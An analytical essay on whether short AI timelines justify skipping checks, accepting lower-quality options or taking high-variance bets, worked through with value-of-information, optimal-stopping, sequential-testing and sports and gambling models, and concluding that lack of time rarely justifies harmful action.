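# How beliefs about AI timelines should change tolerance for imperfect or risky interventions

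## What is the dispute about short AI timelines and riskier action?

AI timelines are a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence of a stated level of ability will arrive, expressed as probabilities, such as 10% by the end of next year and 50% by 2032. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability within the next few years. Timelines matter to people who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, because most of what they can do about it is slow. A law may take years to pass, and a new research field takes longer to grow. An intervention is any action meant to make the arrival of advanced AI go better, such as a grant, a campaign, a law or a safety measure. Every intervention has an uncertain deadline, after which it can no longer help.

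The dispute is over how short AI timelines should change people's standards for action. Some think funders, campaigners, AI developers and governments should now take bigger risks, run fewer tests and accept rougher work. Others think well-meaning people use this reasoning to persuade themselves that harmful actions are justified.

Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace made the clearest case for boldness in late 2022 (the ideas were his, and she wrote them up). They were answering Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who had argued that the right actions mostly do not depend on timelines. Campos and Ace argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives before 2030, the best strategies will have more variance, meaning a wider spread of possible results. They were 75% confident that this claim is truer of an early arrival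 than of a late one. That figure is not an estimate of how often a given gamble would succeed.

Campos and Ace reasoned that an actor with only a few years cannot try many strategies or wait for the slow, safe ones to work. They framed this as a trade-off between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far), and argued that an actor with less time should switch to exploitation sooner. They acknowledged that this approach carries more downside risk and might miss the best option.

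They gave two examples. In one, a funder badly wants a certain organisation to exist, and the would-be founders are good but not ideal. If AGI is coming after 2030, the funder should most likely wait a couple of years for better founders, but if it is coming sooner, the funder probably shouldn't wait. In the other, an organisation is deciding whether to spend a few more years understanding AI governance before entering the field. They wrote that shorter timelines should lower the threshold for trying an idea.

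Campos and Ace recommended bolder action only in some cases. With 60% confidence, they advised people with short timelines against publicising the risks of AGI to the general public, because explaining why AI is dangerous also means explaining why it is powerful, and governments might respond by joining the race.

One commenter objected that nobody should treat a timeline as a single date. People quote a median as shorthand for their whole probability distribution, then argue as if the median were all they believed. In the commenter's view, "plays for variance", bold moves that risk a lot for an unlikely success, look good only to people who make this mistake. Anyone with a suitably broad distribution, even one with an early median, should usually find that such a move loses more if AI comes late than it gains if AI comes soon. The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When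 any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often.

Campos agreed that large funders should plan over the whole distribution of timelines and hedge against late arrival, for instance by paying for AI safety work in China. But he argued that a single person or small organisation cannot realistically do this and does better to pick a year by which to have solved its part of the problem. He also thought people in AI governance were too averse to risk. He said that caution serves them well in their daily work and that in most fields it is sensible to accept a two-year delay to get better founders, so they bring the same habit to AI governance, where it is not.

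The commenter and Campos were partly addressing different questions. The commenter worried about actions that do harm if AI turns out to be far off. Campos responded with the example of a decent project that has merely decent founders, which is hardly a high-variance bet. His claim about excessive caution was an impression, and he gave no evidence for it. A small organisation may well need a working date to plan around, but having one does not reduce the damage it causes if the date is wrong.

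### Timelines as distributions

People often confuse a probability distribution over arrival dates with a prediction of a single date, and forecasters have had to correct them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the distribution has a long tail. Superhuman AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it might take decades, and the probability in those later decades makes the median later than the most likely year.

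A change in the median should matter more when the median is already near. The commenter reckoned that moving it by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points, which is about right when the median is a decade away. Under the simplest distribution, in which AGI that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year, moving the median from ten years away to eight raises the chance of arrival within three years from 19% to 23%. Moving it from three years away to one raises the chance of arrival within one year from 21% to 50%. A revision that would have been minor in 2022 can therefore be a large change of belief in 2026.

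A timeline also has to state which level of AI ability it predicts. One participant in a discussion of *Broad Timelines* complained that nobody knows how to tell when "AI could take over from humanity" becomes true, and expected people to argue for years over whether it had. Forecasters now use narrower milestones, so two groups can seem to disagree about the date when they are forecasting different events.

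### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

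Twelve weeks later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human ones working without AI. Previously, even the author who expected this soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The group now gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

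Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Under the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

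The model's makers were right to change their forecasts after something happened that the model had rated at under 4%, but they could not say with any confidence what was wrong with the model. For the new forecasts, they kept it unchanged and counted only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, alongside several simpler extrapolations. The new forecasts should be held loosely for that reason, and because they rely heavily on one evaluator's estimate, with a wide range, for one company. People who give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 also give a 35% to 65% chance that it will not arrive by then. So even on one of the shortest published timelines, an intervention that helps only if such AI arrives by the end of 2027 could easily fail to help.

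Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028, according to the November news story *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Earlier in the year, Sentinel had given a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039, for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. These dates may refer to different levels of ability, so the gap between 2039 and 2028 is a poor measure of how far the group has moved.

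Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when, if at all before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer was 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and 2050 among experts. The wording of the question makes these dates somewhat later, because it requires a system that is on sale and a majority willing to call it AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters were among the least accurate, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the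 panel's dates, though underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't show how wrong a forecaster will be over twenty years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They disagree with the short-timelines camp about what will determine the speed of that transformation, rather than about a date. They think it will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly, a view Narayanan and Kapoor developed the year before in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. They also doubt that AI is close to running AI research on its own, because they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own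 first tests, expert reviewers flatly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. METR's estimate can still be right, since AI may double the speed of a laboratory of human researchers without being able to write an acceptable paper alone.

Two people can agree on when very capable AI will arrive and still disagree about how long an intervention has left to work. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, many deadlines for interventions fall well after that arrival, and a programme to harden hospitals against cyberattacks could go on helping for years. Lifland and colleagues expect some deadlines to fall before it. They warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe, and security added after the theft is no use.

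Some campaigners would rather stop discussing timelines. *Enough about AI timelines, we already know what we need to* (2025) argues that people should choose interventions that make sense on any timeline, such as the campaign group PauseAI's demand for a halt to development. A reply in the same exchange agreed that people plan too much around a median year. But supporters of a demand that suits every timeline still have to decide how long to spend testing the message and whom to consult first, and those decisions depend on how much time there is.

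### Four things that "tolerating imperfection" can mean

Campos and Ace linked the case for variance to accepting downside risk and possibly missing the best option. People who talk loosely about "lowering the bar" also include doing fewer checks. Someone can accept any of these three without accepting the others.

An intervention can have high variance but hardly any downside risk, which is the chance and size of results worse than doing nothing. For example, a funder who backs a long-shot research project will most likely get nothing but might get a great deal. If the project fails, the only loss is the money.

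Downside risk can grow without any increase in variance. Suppose a campaign group replaces a demand that most legislators find reasonable with one that irritates them. The possible results may be no more spread out than before, but they are all worse, and in more of them the group would have done better to do nothing.

A check is any step taken before acting to find out whether the action is sound, such as a test, a review or a consultation. Skipping a check does not make the action itself better or worse. A developer that releases a model without the last round of safety tests may be releasing a safe model without knowing it. Lifland and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in November. They wrote that they wanted to publish their forecast quickly because of the urgency, so the modelling might contain errors, and they asked readers to send corrections. They can correct a blog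 post the next day, but a reader who has already acted on a wrong number cannot undo that as easily.

Quality is how good an option is compared with the best of its kind. The good-but-not-ideal founders fall short only on quality. The funder may have spent months vetting them, without skipping any checks, and know exactly what it is getting. It has no special reason to fear harm or to find the results hard to predict, but it expects the organisation to do somewhat less good than a better-led one would.

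The argument from lack of time supports some of these concessions better than others. Having less time to search is a direct reason to check less and to accept lower quality. It is a weaker reason to favour variance, since a person in a hurry could just as well pick the most dependable option available. Campos and Ace justify variance with a further claim, that the slow strategies a short deadline rules out are also the less risky ones. That may often be true, but it has to be shown case by case. The argument gives the least support for accepting downside risk, because doing nothing is always an alternative to an option that might do harm, and it takes no time to find.

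### Who faces the choice

Funders decide whether to back second-best teams and unproven ideas, and leaders of organisations decide whether to launch before they understand the field. Campaigners choose between using a rough message now and a tested one later. Developers decide how much to test a model for safety before they train it further or release it, and governments decide whether to legislate on incomplete evidence. A funder that backs a harmless failure loses mainly its own money, while a developer that skips a safety test endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

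Some people who expect short timelines favour slowing down rather than haste. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their forecast that developers should stop or slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Three weeks later, Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The company had also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors.

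## How much checking is worth doing before a deadline?

Anthropic's six-week delay takes up a much larger share of the remaining time for someone who expects to have three months left than for someone who expects ten years. Whether a wait is worth it also depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better they expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

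Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966 in *Information Value Theory*. He considered a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked what it would be worth to the company to learn the lowest rival bid beforehand. The company can work out its best bid, and the profit it should expect, without that knowledge. It can also work out its best bid for every figure the rival bid might turn out to be, and average those profits by their probability. The value of the information is the difference:

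value of information = E[max over a of E(U | a, I)] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here *a* is the action, *U* is its result, *I* is the information, and *E* is an average weighted by probability. By this definition, information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. For example, a funder who would make the same grant whatever the reviewers said gains nothing by asking them.

Howard's formula does not include a deadline. The simplest way to add one is to assume that it is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then e^(−λt), and the expected time left is 1/λ years. At a rate of 0.5, for example, the expected time left is two years, and there is a 61% chance that the deadline has not arrived after one year.

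### A year of study against an uncertain deadline

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining 100 units of value and a 40% chance of losing 100, compared with doing nothing. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Suppose also that a year of study would show for certain which result to expect. Someone with unlimited time would study first and act only if the result would be good, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The value of the information is therefore 60 − 20 = 40.

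With a deadline, the value of studying first falls from 60 to 60e^(−λ), because the study is worth nothing if the deadline arrives before it is finished. Studying first is worth 54 with an expected ten years left, 36 with two years, and 8 with half a year. Acting now is worth 20 in every case because it involves no waiting. The two choices are equally good when 60e^(−λ) = 20, which happens when the expected time left is 0.91 years.

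That is a very short time, with a two-in-three chance that the deadline arrives within the year. Studying first is worth 60 times the chance of still being in time, so it beats the 20 expected from acting at once whenever that chance is above one third, whether or not the deadline arrives at a constant rate. Lifland and colleagues give a range of 35% to 65% for top-expert AI before 2028, a little over a year away. If its arrival is the deadline, studying first is worth 21 at the top of that range and 39 at the bottom. So even that forecast does not quite rule out a year of study here, although the example favours studying by assuming that the study is never wrong.

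The value of a check depends on how long it takes relative to the time left. With half a year to go, a year-long study is a mistake, but a perfect check would be worth 51 if it took a month and 58 if it took a week. An eighteen-day check with half a year left is worth 54, the same as a year-long check with ten years left. The claim "We don't have time to check" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says how long the check takes.

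How long a check is worth doing also depends on the actor's confidence. When p is the probability that the action is good and m is the expected time left, a perfect check is worth doing if it takes less than m × ln(p/(2p − 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is above one half. The table gives the longest worthwhile check in months.

| Probability that the action is good | 10 years left | 2 years left | 6 months left |
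|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 132 | 26 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The longest worthwhile check shrinks to a fifth of its length when the expected time falls from ten years to two, and to about a ninth when confidence rises from 60% to 90%. An actor who overrates their own judgement will therefore skip too many checks, and may attribute this to the timeline when most of the error comes from overconfidence.

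### When the action looks harmful

If the probability of success is 0.4 instead of 0.6 and everything else stays the same, acting without a check is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. Without more information, the best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Studying first is worth 40e^(−λ), which comes to 36 with an expected ten years left, 24 with two years and 5 with half a year.

The value of studying falls towards zero as the deadline gets nearer, but it never drops below the −20 from acting blind, so an actor who faces that loss and has no time for the study should not act. In both versions of the example the information is worth 40 when there is no deadline, but urgency has opposite effects on the two actors. It can lead the one who starts at 0.6 to act unchecked, while the other only loses the chance to find out that the action was good after all.

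A deadline lowers the value of waiting but does not raise the value of acting. Acting without checking makes sense only if the expected result is already better than doing nothing, and a better-than-even chance of success does not guarantee this. If the possible loss in the first example were 200 instead of 100, the action would still succeed 60% of the time, but its expected value would be −20.

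Doing nothing counts as zero in the example even if it leads to disaster, because the gains and losses are relative to what would happen without the action. If disaster is the likely default, averting it is a very large gain and hastening it is a correspondingly large loss. Short timelines can be a good reason to revise those numbers, for instance if AI's early arrival leaves less time for anyone else to solve the problem. But the claim that short timelines change the action's effects needs its own evidence.

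### Rough, quick and costly checks

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the year-long study is right with probability a, whether the action is good or bad, and the actor goes ahead only after a favourable answer. For the action that starts with a 0.6 probability of being good, the expected result before allowing for the deadline is 100 × [0.6a − 0.4(1 − a)] = 100a − 40. A study that is right 90% of the time gives an expected result of 50, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 30.

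At 60% accuracy the figure is 20, no better than acting now. If the accuracy is lower, the actor should ignore the result, because even after an unfavourable one the action would be more likely good than bad. A check with 60% accuracy or less isn't worth even a day's delay. People who drop it because they expect short timelines are right to do so, but it wouldn't be worth doing on long timelines either.

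A slow check has to be more accurate to be worth doing before a deadline. If the actor expects to have two years left, a year-long study that is right 80% of the time is worth 24, slightly more than acting now. If the study is right only 70% of the time, it is worth 18, and the actor should skip it.

Speed can make up for lower accuracy. For the same action, the next table compares the perfect one-year study with a one-month check that is right 80% of the time.

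| Expected time left | Act now | One-month check, right 80% of the time | One-year check, always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 40 | 54 |
| 2 years | 20 | 38 | 36 |
| 6 months | 20 | 34 | 8 |
| 1 month | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The month-long check becomes the better choice once the expected time left falls below about 2.3 years, and acting with no check becomes best only below about six weeks. Between those two points, an actor whose timelines have shortened should switch to a faster, rougher check rather than drop checks altogether. The exact figures depend on the two checks in the table, but there will be a range like this whenever a fast and moderately reliable check is available.

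Checks also take money and effort, which the actor spends even if the deadline arrives first. With an expected two years left, the perfect study improves on acting now by 16 for the action that starts at 0.6, so the actor should spend at most 16 on it. For the action that starts at 0.4, the limit is 24. If the study would take more than 24, both actors should skip it. The one at 0.6 should then go ahead, and the one at 0.4 should give up the action.

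These calculations assume that all work stops during the check. If a campaign can train volunteers while it tests its message, the check delays the launch by less than its own length, and only that delay counts. The calculations also assume that an action taken in time gains the full 100, however late it starts. If an intervention instead did good steadily from its launch until the deadline, a delay of t years would still multiply the expected good by e^(−λt), because under a constant rate the expected time left is 1/λ years at any point before the deadline. Finally, the calculations treat every mistake as a loss of 100, although an irreversible mistake may do far more harm.

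### How good an option to accept

An actor can look for a better option instead of studying one. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop searching or testing and act. In a search, the best rule is usually an acceptance threshold, the lowest quality at which taking an option is better than continuing to look.

*Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) traces this problem to the mathematician Arthur Cayley, who imagined a player drawing lottery tickets from an urn and deciding after each draw whether to stop. If the tickets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player with one draw can expect 2.5. The expected value rises to 3.17 with two draws and 3.54 with three, according to *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, which accompanies Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping. With four draws, the player can wait for the 4.

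In the version now known as the Cayley–Moser problem, each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The searcher sees the offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, with no going back. The searcher can work out when to accept by starting from the last offer and reasoning backward. With one offer still to come, refusing the present one leads to 0.5 on average, so the searcher should accept anything above 0.5. With two still to come, there is a half chance that the next offer beats 0.5, in which case it averages 0.75. Otherwise the searcher refuses again and gets 0.5 on average from the last offer. Refusing the present offer therefore leads to 0.625 on average, the midpoint of 0.75 and 0.5, so the threshold is 0.625.

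Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, gives the general rule. If μₙ is the threshold with n draws still to come, then

μₙ = ½(1 + μₙ₋₁²), starting from μ₀ = 0

Repeating the step nine times gives a threshold of 0.85 when nine draws remain. Each threshold is also the expected result of a search with that many draws, so a searcher expects 0.86 when starting with ten draws and 0.70 when starting with three.

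This is an exact form of the explore-and-exploit reasoning in Campos and Ace's post, and that reasoning is correct in this setting. Someone who will see only three more founding teams should accept some teams that they would reject if ten more were coming. Gnedin's results imply that, in a long search, the expected shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is about 2 divided by the number of draws. Halving the number of draws from 100 to 50 therefore lowers the expected quality only from about 0.98 to 0.96, while halving it from four to two lowers it from 0.74 to 0.625, so losing half the time matters most when there was little to begin with. Gnedin also reports that the best rule stops, on average, after about a third of the available draws, so a good searcher with plenty of time leaves most of it unused.

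The threshold falls because refused offers disappear. If they stayed open and looking were free, a searcher with ten draws would look at all ten and take the best, which has an expected value of 0.91. The searcher would have no reason to settle for less as the end approached. A funder who can go back to last year's second-choice team is partly in this position.

The searcher also has to know in advance how good offers tend to be. A searcher who doesn't know this has to spend some of the time learning it. The standard model is the secretary problem, in which an employer can only rank each applicant against those already seen and succeeds only by hiring the best one. The lecture notes *Optimal Stopping* show that, with a long list of applicants, the employer does best to pass over the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than everyone so far. This rule finds the best applicant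 37% of the time.

Two variations in *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* bear directly on haste. In the first, not knowing when the search will end is a reason to commit early. The employer knows only that every number of applicants up to some maximum is equally likely, and should let only about 13.5% of that maximum go by before being ready to hire. The chance of success falls to 27%. In the second, the possibility of a harmful choice is a reason to keep looking for longer. The number of applicants is known, but hiring the wrong person loses as much as hiring the right one gains, and hiring nobody brings neither gain nor loss. The employer should then let about 61% go by.

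### Searching when the deadline could come at any time

The Cayley–Moser searcher knows exactly how many offers remain, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI. Ferguson's textbook poses a closer problem as an exercise in *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*. Somebody has to assign a job to a processor before a deadline that arrives at random, at a constant rate. Processors arrive one at a time, and each one's value is known on arrival. If the deadline comes first, the job earns a fixed fallback amount.

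Suppose that offers have values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that reaching the deadline without accepting one is worth 0. The lowest value worth accepting is then (1 − √(1 − β²))/β, where β is the chance that the next offer arrives before the deadline. If offers arrive at random, one every three months on average, this threshold falls from 0.80 with an expected ten years left to 0.61 with two years and 0.38 with half a year.

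But if the rate is constant, the bar does not fall as time passes. A searcher who has not reached the deadline after two years is in the same position as on the first day, and should use the same threshold. *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (2024) proves that when the search has the same chance of ending after every offer, the best rule is to take the first offer above one fixed value. Under a timeline of this kind, a funder should lower the bar if they learn that AI is likely to arrive sooner than they had thought, but not merely because another year has passed.

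Being able to return to earlier offers makes no difference here, unlike in the search with a fixed number of draws. The threshold stays constant, so any earlier offer good enough to accept now would have been accepted when it came.

### Offers that can do harm

Every offer so far has been worth at least something, so a hasty searcher could at worst end up with a poor option. Suppose instead that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, where a negative offer is worse than doing nothing, and that the searcher may refuse them all. Working backward from the last draw then gives a threshold of ¼(1 + v)², where v is the threshold with one fewer draw to come, and the threshold is zero when no draws remain. The table compares this with the original problem and with a search in which the searcher must take the last offer if they have refused all the others.

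| Draws still to come | Offers from 0 to 1 | Offers from −1 to 1, refusing all is possible | Offers from −1 to 1, taking one is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If a searcher can refuse every offer, the threshold for accepting one falls to zero at the last draw. It cannot go lower, because it equals the value of continuing to search, and a searcher who continues can always end up doing nothing. A searcher has a reason to accept a harmful offer only in the version where they must accept some offer.

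The same limit holds under other assumptions about time. In Katriel's model, offers arrive at random before a fixed date and can be negative. If the searcher expects N more offers between −1 and 1 and can fall back on doing nothing, the threshold is N/(N + 4), which reaches zero only when no time remains. If the deadline could arrive at any moment, the answers to Ferguson's exercises give a threshold of (2 − β − 2√(1 − β))/β, where β is the chance that another offer arrives before the deadline. With an offer every three months, the threshold is 0.73 with an expected ten years left, 0.50 with two years, 0.27 with half a year and still 0.02 with one week.

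In these models, running out of time is a reason to accept an option that does less good, or even almost none, but never one that does harm on average. This result holds when the searcher can choose to do nothing and can see what each offer is worth. Someone who says "we have to do something" is denying the first condition, and should explain why doing nothing isn't an option. The second condition often fails in practice, because a funder can't reliably judge the value of a new organisation from its application.

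### Testing while time runs out

When an option's quality is hidden, an actor has to gather evidence and decide when they have enough. The one-year study was a crude model of this because its answer arrived all at once on the last day. Evidence usually comes in gradually, and the actor can stop gathering it at any point.

The classic method for deciding when to stop checking is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A tester starts with a probability that a hypothesis is true, updates it after each observation, and stops when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. If every observation requires the same resources and there is no deadline, the thresholds stay fixed, so stopping on the hundredth day requires evidence as strong as stopping on the first.

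Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added an uncertain deadline. Their tester chooses between two hypotheses and receives a small penalty for each unit of time, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and another penalty for missing the deadline. They proved that the two thresholds of evidence for choosing a hypothesis move closer together as time passes, or at least never move apart, so the tester demands strong evidence early on and settles for weaker evidence later.

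They illustrated this with very weak evidence, like tosses of a coin that lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time. Starting from even odds, a tester would need eleven more heads than tails to become 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When the deadline was known, the confidence the tester needed before answering fell smoothly as it approached, and at the last opportunity the tester answered whatever the evidence. When the deadline was more uncertain but had the same average, the required confidence fell earlier because time might run out sooner.

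Frazier and Yu also varied the penalty for missing the deadline from half the cost of an error to a thousand times that cost. A larger penalty made the tester decide sooner, but only by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the penalty. A tester who knows roughly when the deadline is can guard against even a terrible penalty by finishing a little early. This is evidence against acting at once just because being too late for AI would be catastrophic. The evidence is weaker when the deadline is hard to predict, because the default deadline in the simulations varied by only about one time unit around an average of forty.

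The proof assumes that, as long as the deadline hasn't arrived, the chance of it arriving in the next month never falls. A constant rate just meets this condition, and the thresholds then stay level, as they do in the search. Frazier and Yu point out that a deadline with two likely periods, one soon and one much later, violates this assumption. Some AI timelines have this shape. Someone might think that AI will either take over its own research by 2028 or run into obstacles that last for decades. If 2028 then passed without AI taking over its own research, they would have good reason to start demanding more evidence again.

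The penalty for missing the deadline also has to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise a tester who is still unsure may prefer to let the deadline pass, and may even become more willing to wait as it approaches. For many interventions, letting the deadline pass means doing nothing, which may be much less harmful than a mistake. Frazier and Yu were modelling people and animals in laboratory tasks, where guessing is better than not answering, which isn't the case for a developer unsure whether a model is safe.

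*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem that fits interventions better. An observer watches a noisy signal of whether a reward is good or harmful, and can accept or refuse the reward until it disappears at an uncertain time. The paper shows that the observer never gains by refusing early, because waiting can lose only the chance to accept, which refusing gives up anyway, so the only reason to stop testing before the end is to accept.

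They credit Ekström and Wang with the case of a constant-rate deadline, described as an interview with a job applicant whom another employer might hire first. For a gamble that gains or loses 100, that case has a short solution. The observer should accept on reaching a confidence of

½ × (1 + 1/√(1 + 8λ/s²))

where s measures the strength of the evidence. Take s = 2, which means that a year of evidence would be enough to get the answer right 84% of the time from even odds. The observer should then want to be 96% sure with an expected ten years left, 85% sure with two years and 72% sure with half a year. However short the time, the figure stays above 50%, the point at which this gamble breaks even.

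This also weakens the earlier conclusion about having half a year. A study that reported only after a full year was worth 8, compared with 20 for acting at once. But when evidence comes in steadily, an observer who starts at 60% and keeps testing until reaching 72% can expect 26. With evidence of this strength, acting immediately at 60% is right only if the expected time left is a month or less.

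In the interview example, the deadline can also depend on the quality of the option. Campbell and colleagues assume that strong candidates become unavailable at a proportional rate at least as high as weak ones, and find that the evidence the observer should demand then need not fall steadily over time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a founding team is good, and that good teams stay available for an average of one year and bad ones for four. If a funder waits a year without learning anything else and the team is still available, the chance that it is good has fallen to 41%, and the value of backing it has fallen from 20 to −17 on the earlier scale. The funder now has a reason to check the team before backing it, even though there was a reason to hurry a year ago.

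## Does running out of time justify high-variance bets?

A funder who has finished checking may still have to choose between a dependable project and a long shot. Campos and Ace thought that the long shot is favoured if AI arrives early. They might be right for two reasons. The funder may be behind, so an ordinarily good result wouldn't be enough, or short of time, so the dependable project wouldn't finish. People who worry about AI often believe they are both behind and short of time, but someone can be far behind with decades to go.

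### Being behind

Suppose possible results follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and only results above 1 count as success. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 0.5, the chance of success is 2%. With the same average, that chance rises to 16% if the standard deviation is 1 and 31% if it is 2. The chance of a result below −1 also rises from 2% to 31%.

The value of the extra variance depends on whether failure can get worse. If every result short of 1 is equally bad, more variance only helps. If a result below −1 does as much harm as a success does good, the gains and losses cancel out. If it does more harm, the actor should minimize variance. An actor whose average result is already above 1 should avoid variance too. With an average of 2 instead of 0, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of success from 98% to 69%.

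If all failures are equally bad, an actor who is behind can accept a lower average outcome in exchange for higher variance. An action with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 has the same 2% chance of success as one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But the first action ends below −1 half the time, so anyone who makes this trade needs to be sure that large failures are no worse than small ones.

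In sport they usually aren't, and Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, worked out how much average an underdog should give up. A team should choose the strategy with the highest value of

Z = (m − m′)/√(v + v′)

where m and m′ are the average scores that the team and its opponent can expect, and v and v′ are the variances of those scores (the squares of their standard deviations). An underdog's Z is negative, so a larger variance brings it closer to zero and makes a win more likely.

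Skinner imagined a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Switching to three-point shots lowers its average score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. Against a slightly better team, it should switch once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, which is about four points with ten possessions left and twenty with fifty left. When many possessions remain, a team should maximise its average score, because the average grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the spread grows only with its square root.

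### Running out of attempts

Skinner uses an example from American football to show how a shortage of time affects the case for risky bets. A team can choose a run that gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards 25% of the time, or a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The run gains the most on average, and the Hail Mary gains much less than either of the others. If the team needs 40 yards and uses only one kind of play, these success rates give it the following chances of getting there.

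| Plays left | Runs | Short passes | Hail Marys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 22% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 10% |

With five plays left, the Hail Mary is the best choice even though its chance of working has fallen from 33% to 10%, because the safer plays' chances have fallen even more. An actor in this position is right to gamble, but has no reason to be more hopeful about the gamble than before.

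Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied the same kind of problem in their book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Their gambler has to reach a fixed sum. Shepp (2009) describes him as a debtor whom the mafia will kill unless he repays in full, so falling one dollar short is no better than going broke. The gambler can play timidly, staking one unit each round, or boldly, staking everything he has or as much as he needs to reach the sum, whichever is less.

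The table shows the chance of turning 10 units into 20 with a fixed stake, both in a game that the gambler wins 55% of the time and in a bet on red in American roulette, which wins 18 times in 38. The figures without a time limit come from a formula in Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must*, which is based on the book.

| Stake per round | 55% odds, no time limit | 55% odds, ten rounds allowed | Roulette odds, no time limit |
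|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.25% | 26% |
| 2 | 73% | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 45% |
| 10 | 55% | 55% | 47% |

A gambler with a 55% chance of winning each bet does best to make many small bets so that his advantage builds up, but at roulette he does best to make as few bets as possible because each one favours the house. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal when the odds are fair or worse, and timid play when they are fair or better.

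The roulette player should therefore bet boldly even with unlimited time. A deadline changes the strategy only for the gambler with good odds, who would need 76 rounds on average to finish with unit bets. If he has only ten rounds, he can succeed with unit bets only by winning all ten. Staking 5 units at a time gives him a slightly better chance than staking everything at once. Staking all 10 units is the best first bet only if he has just one or two rounds.

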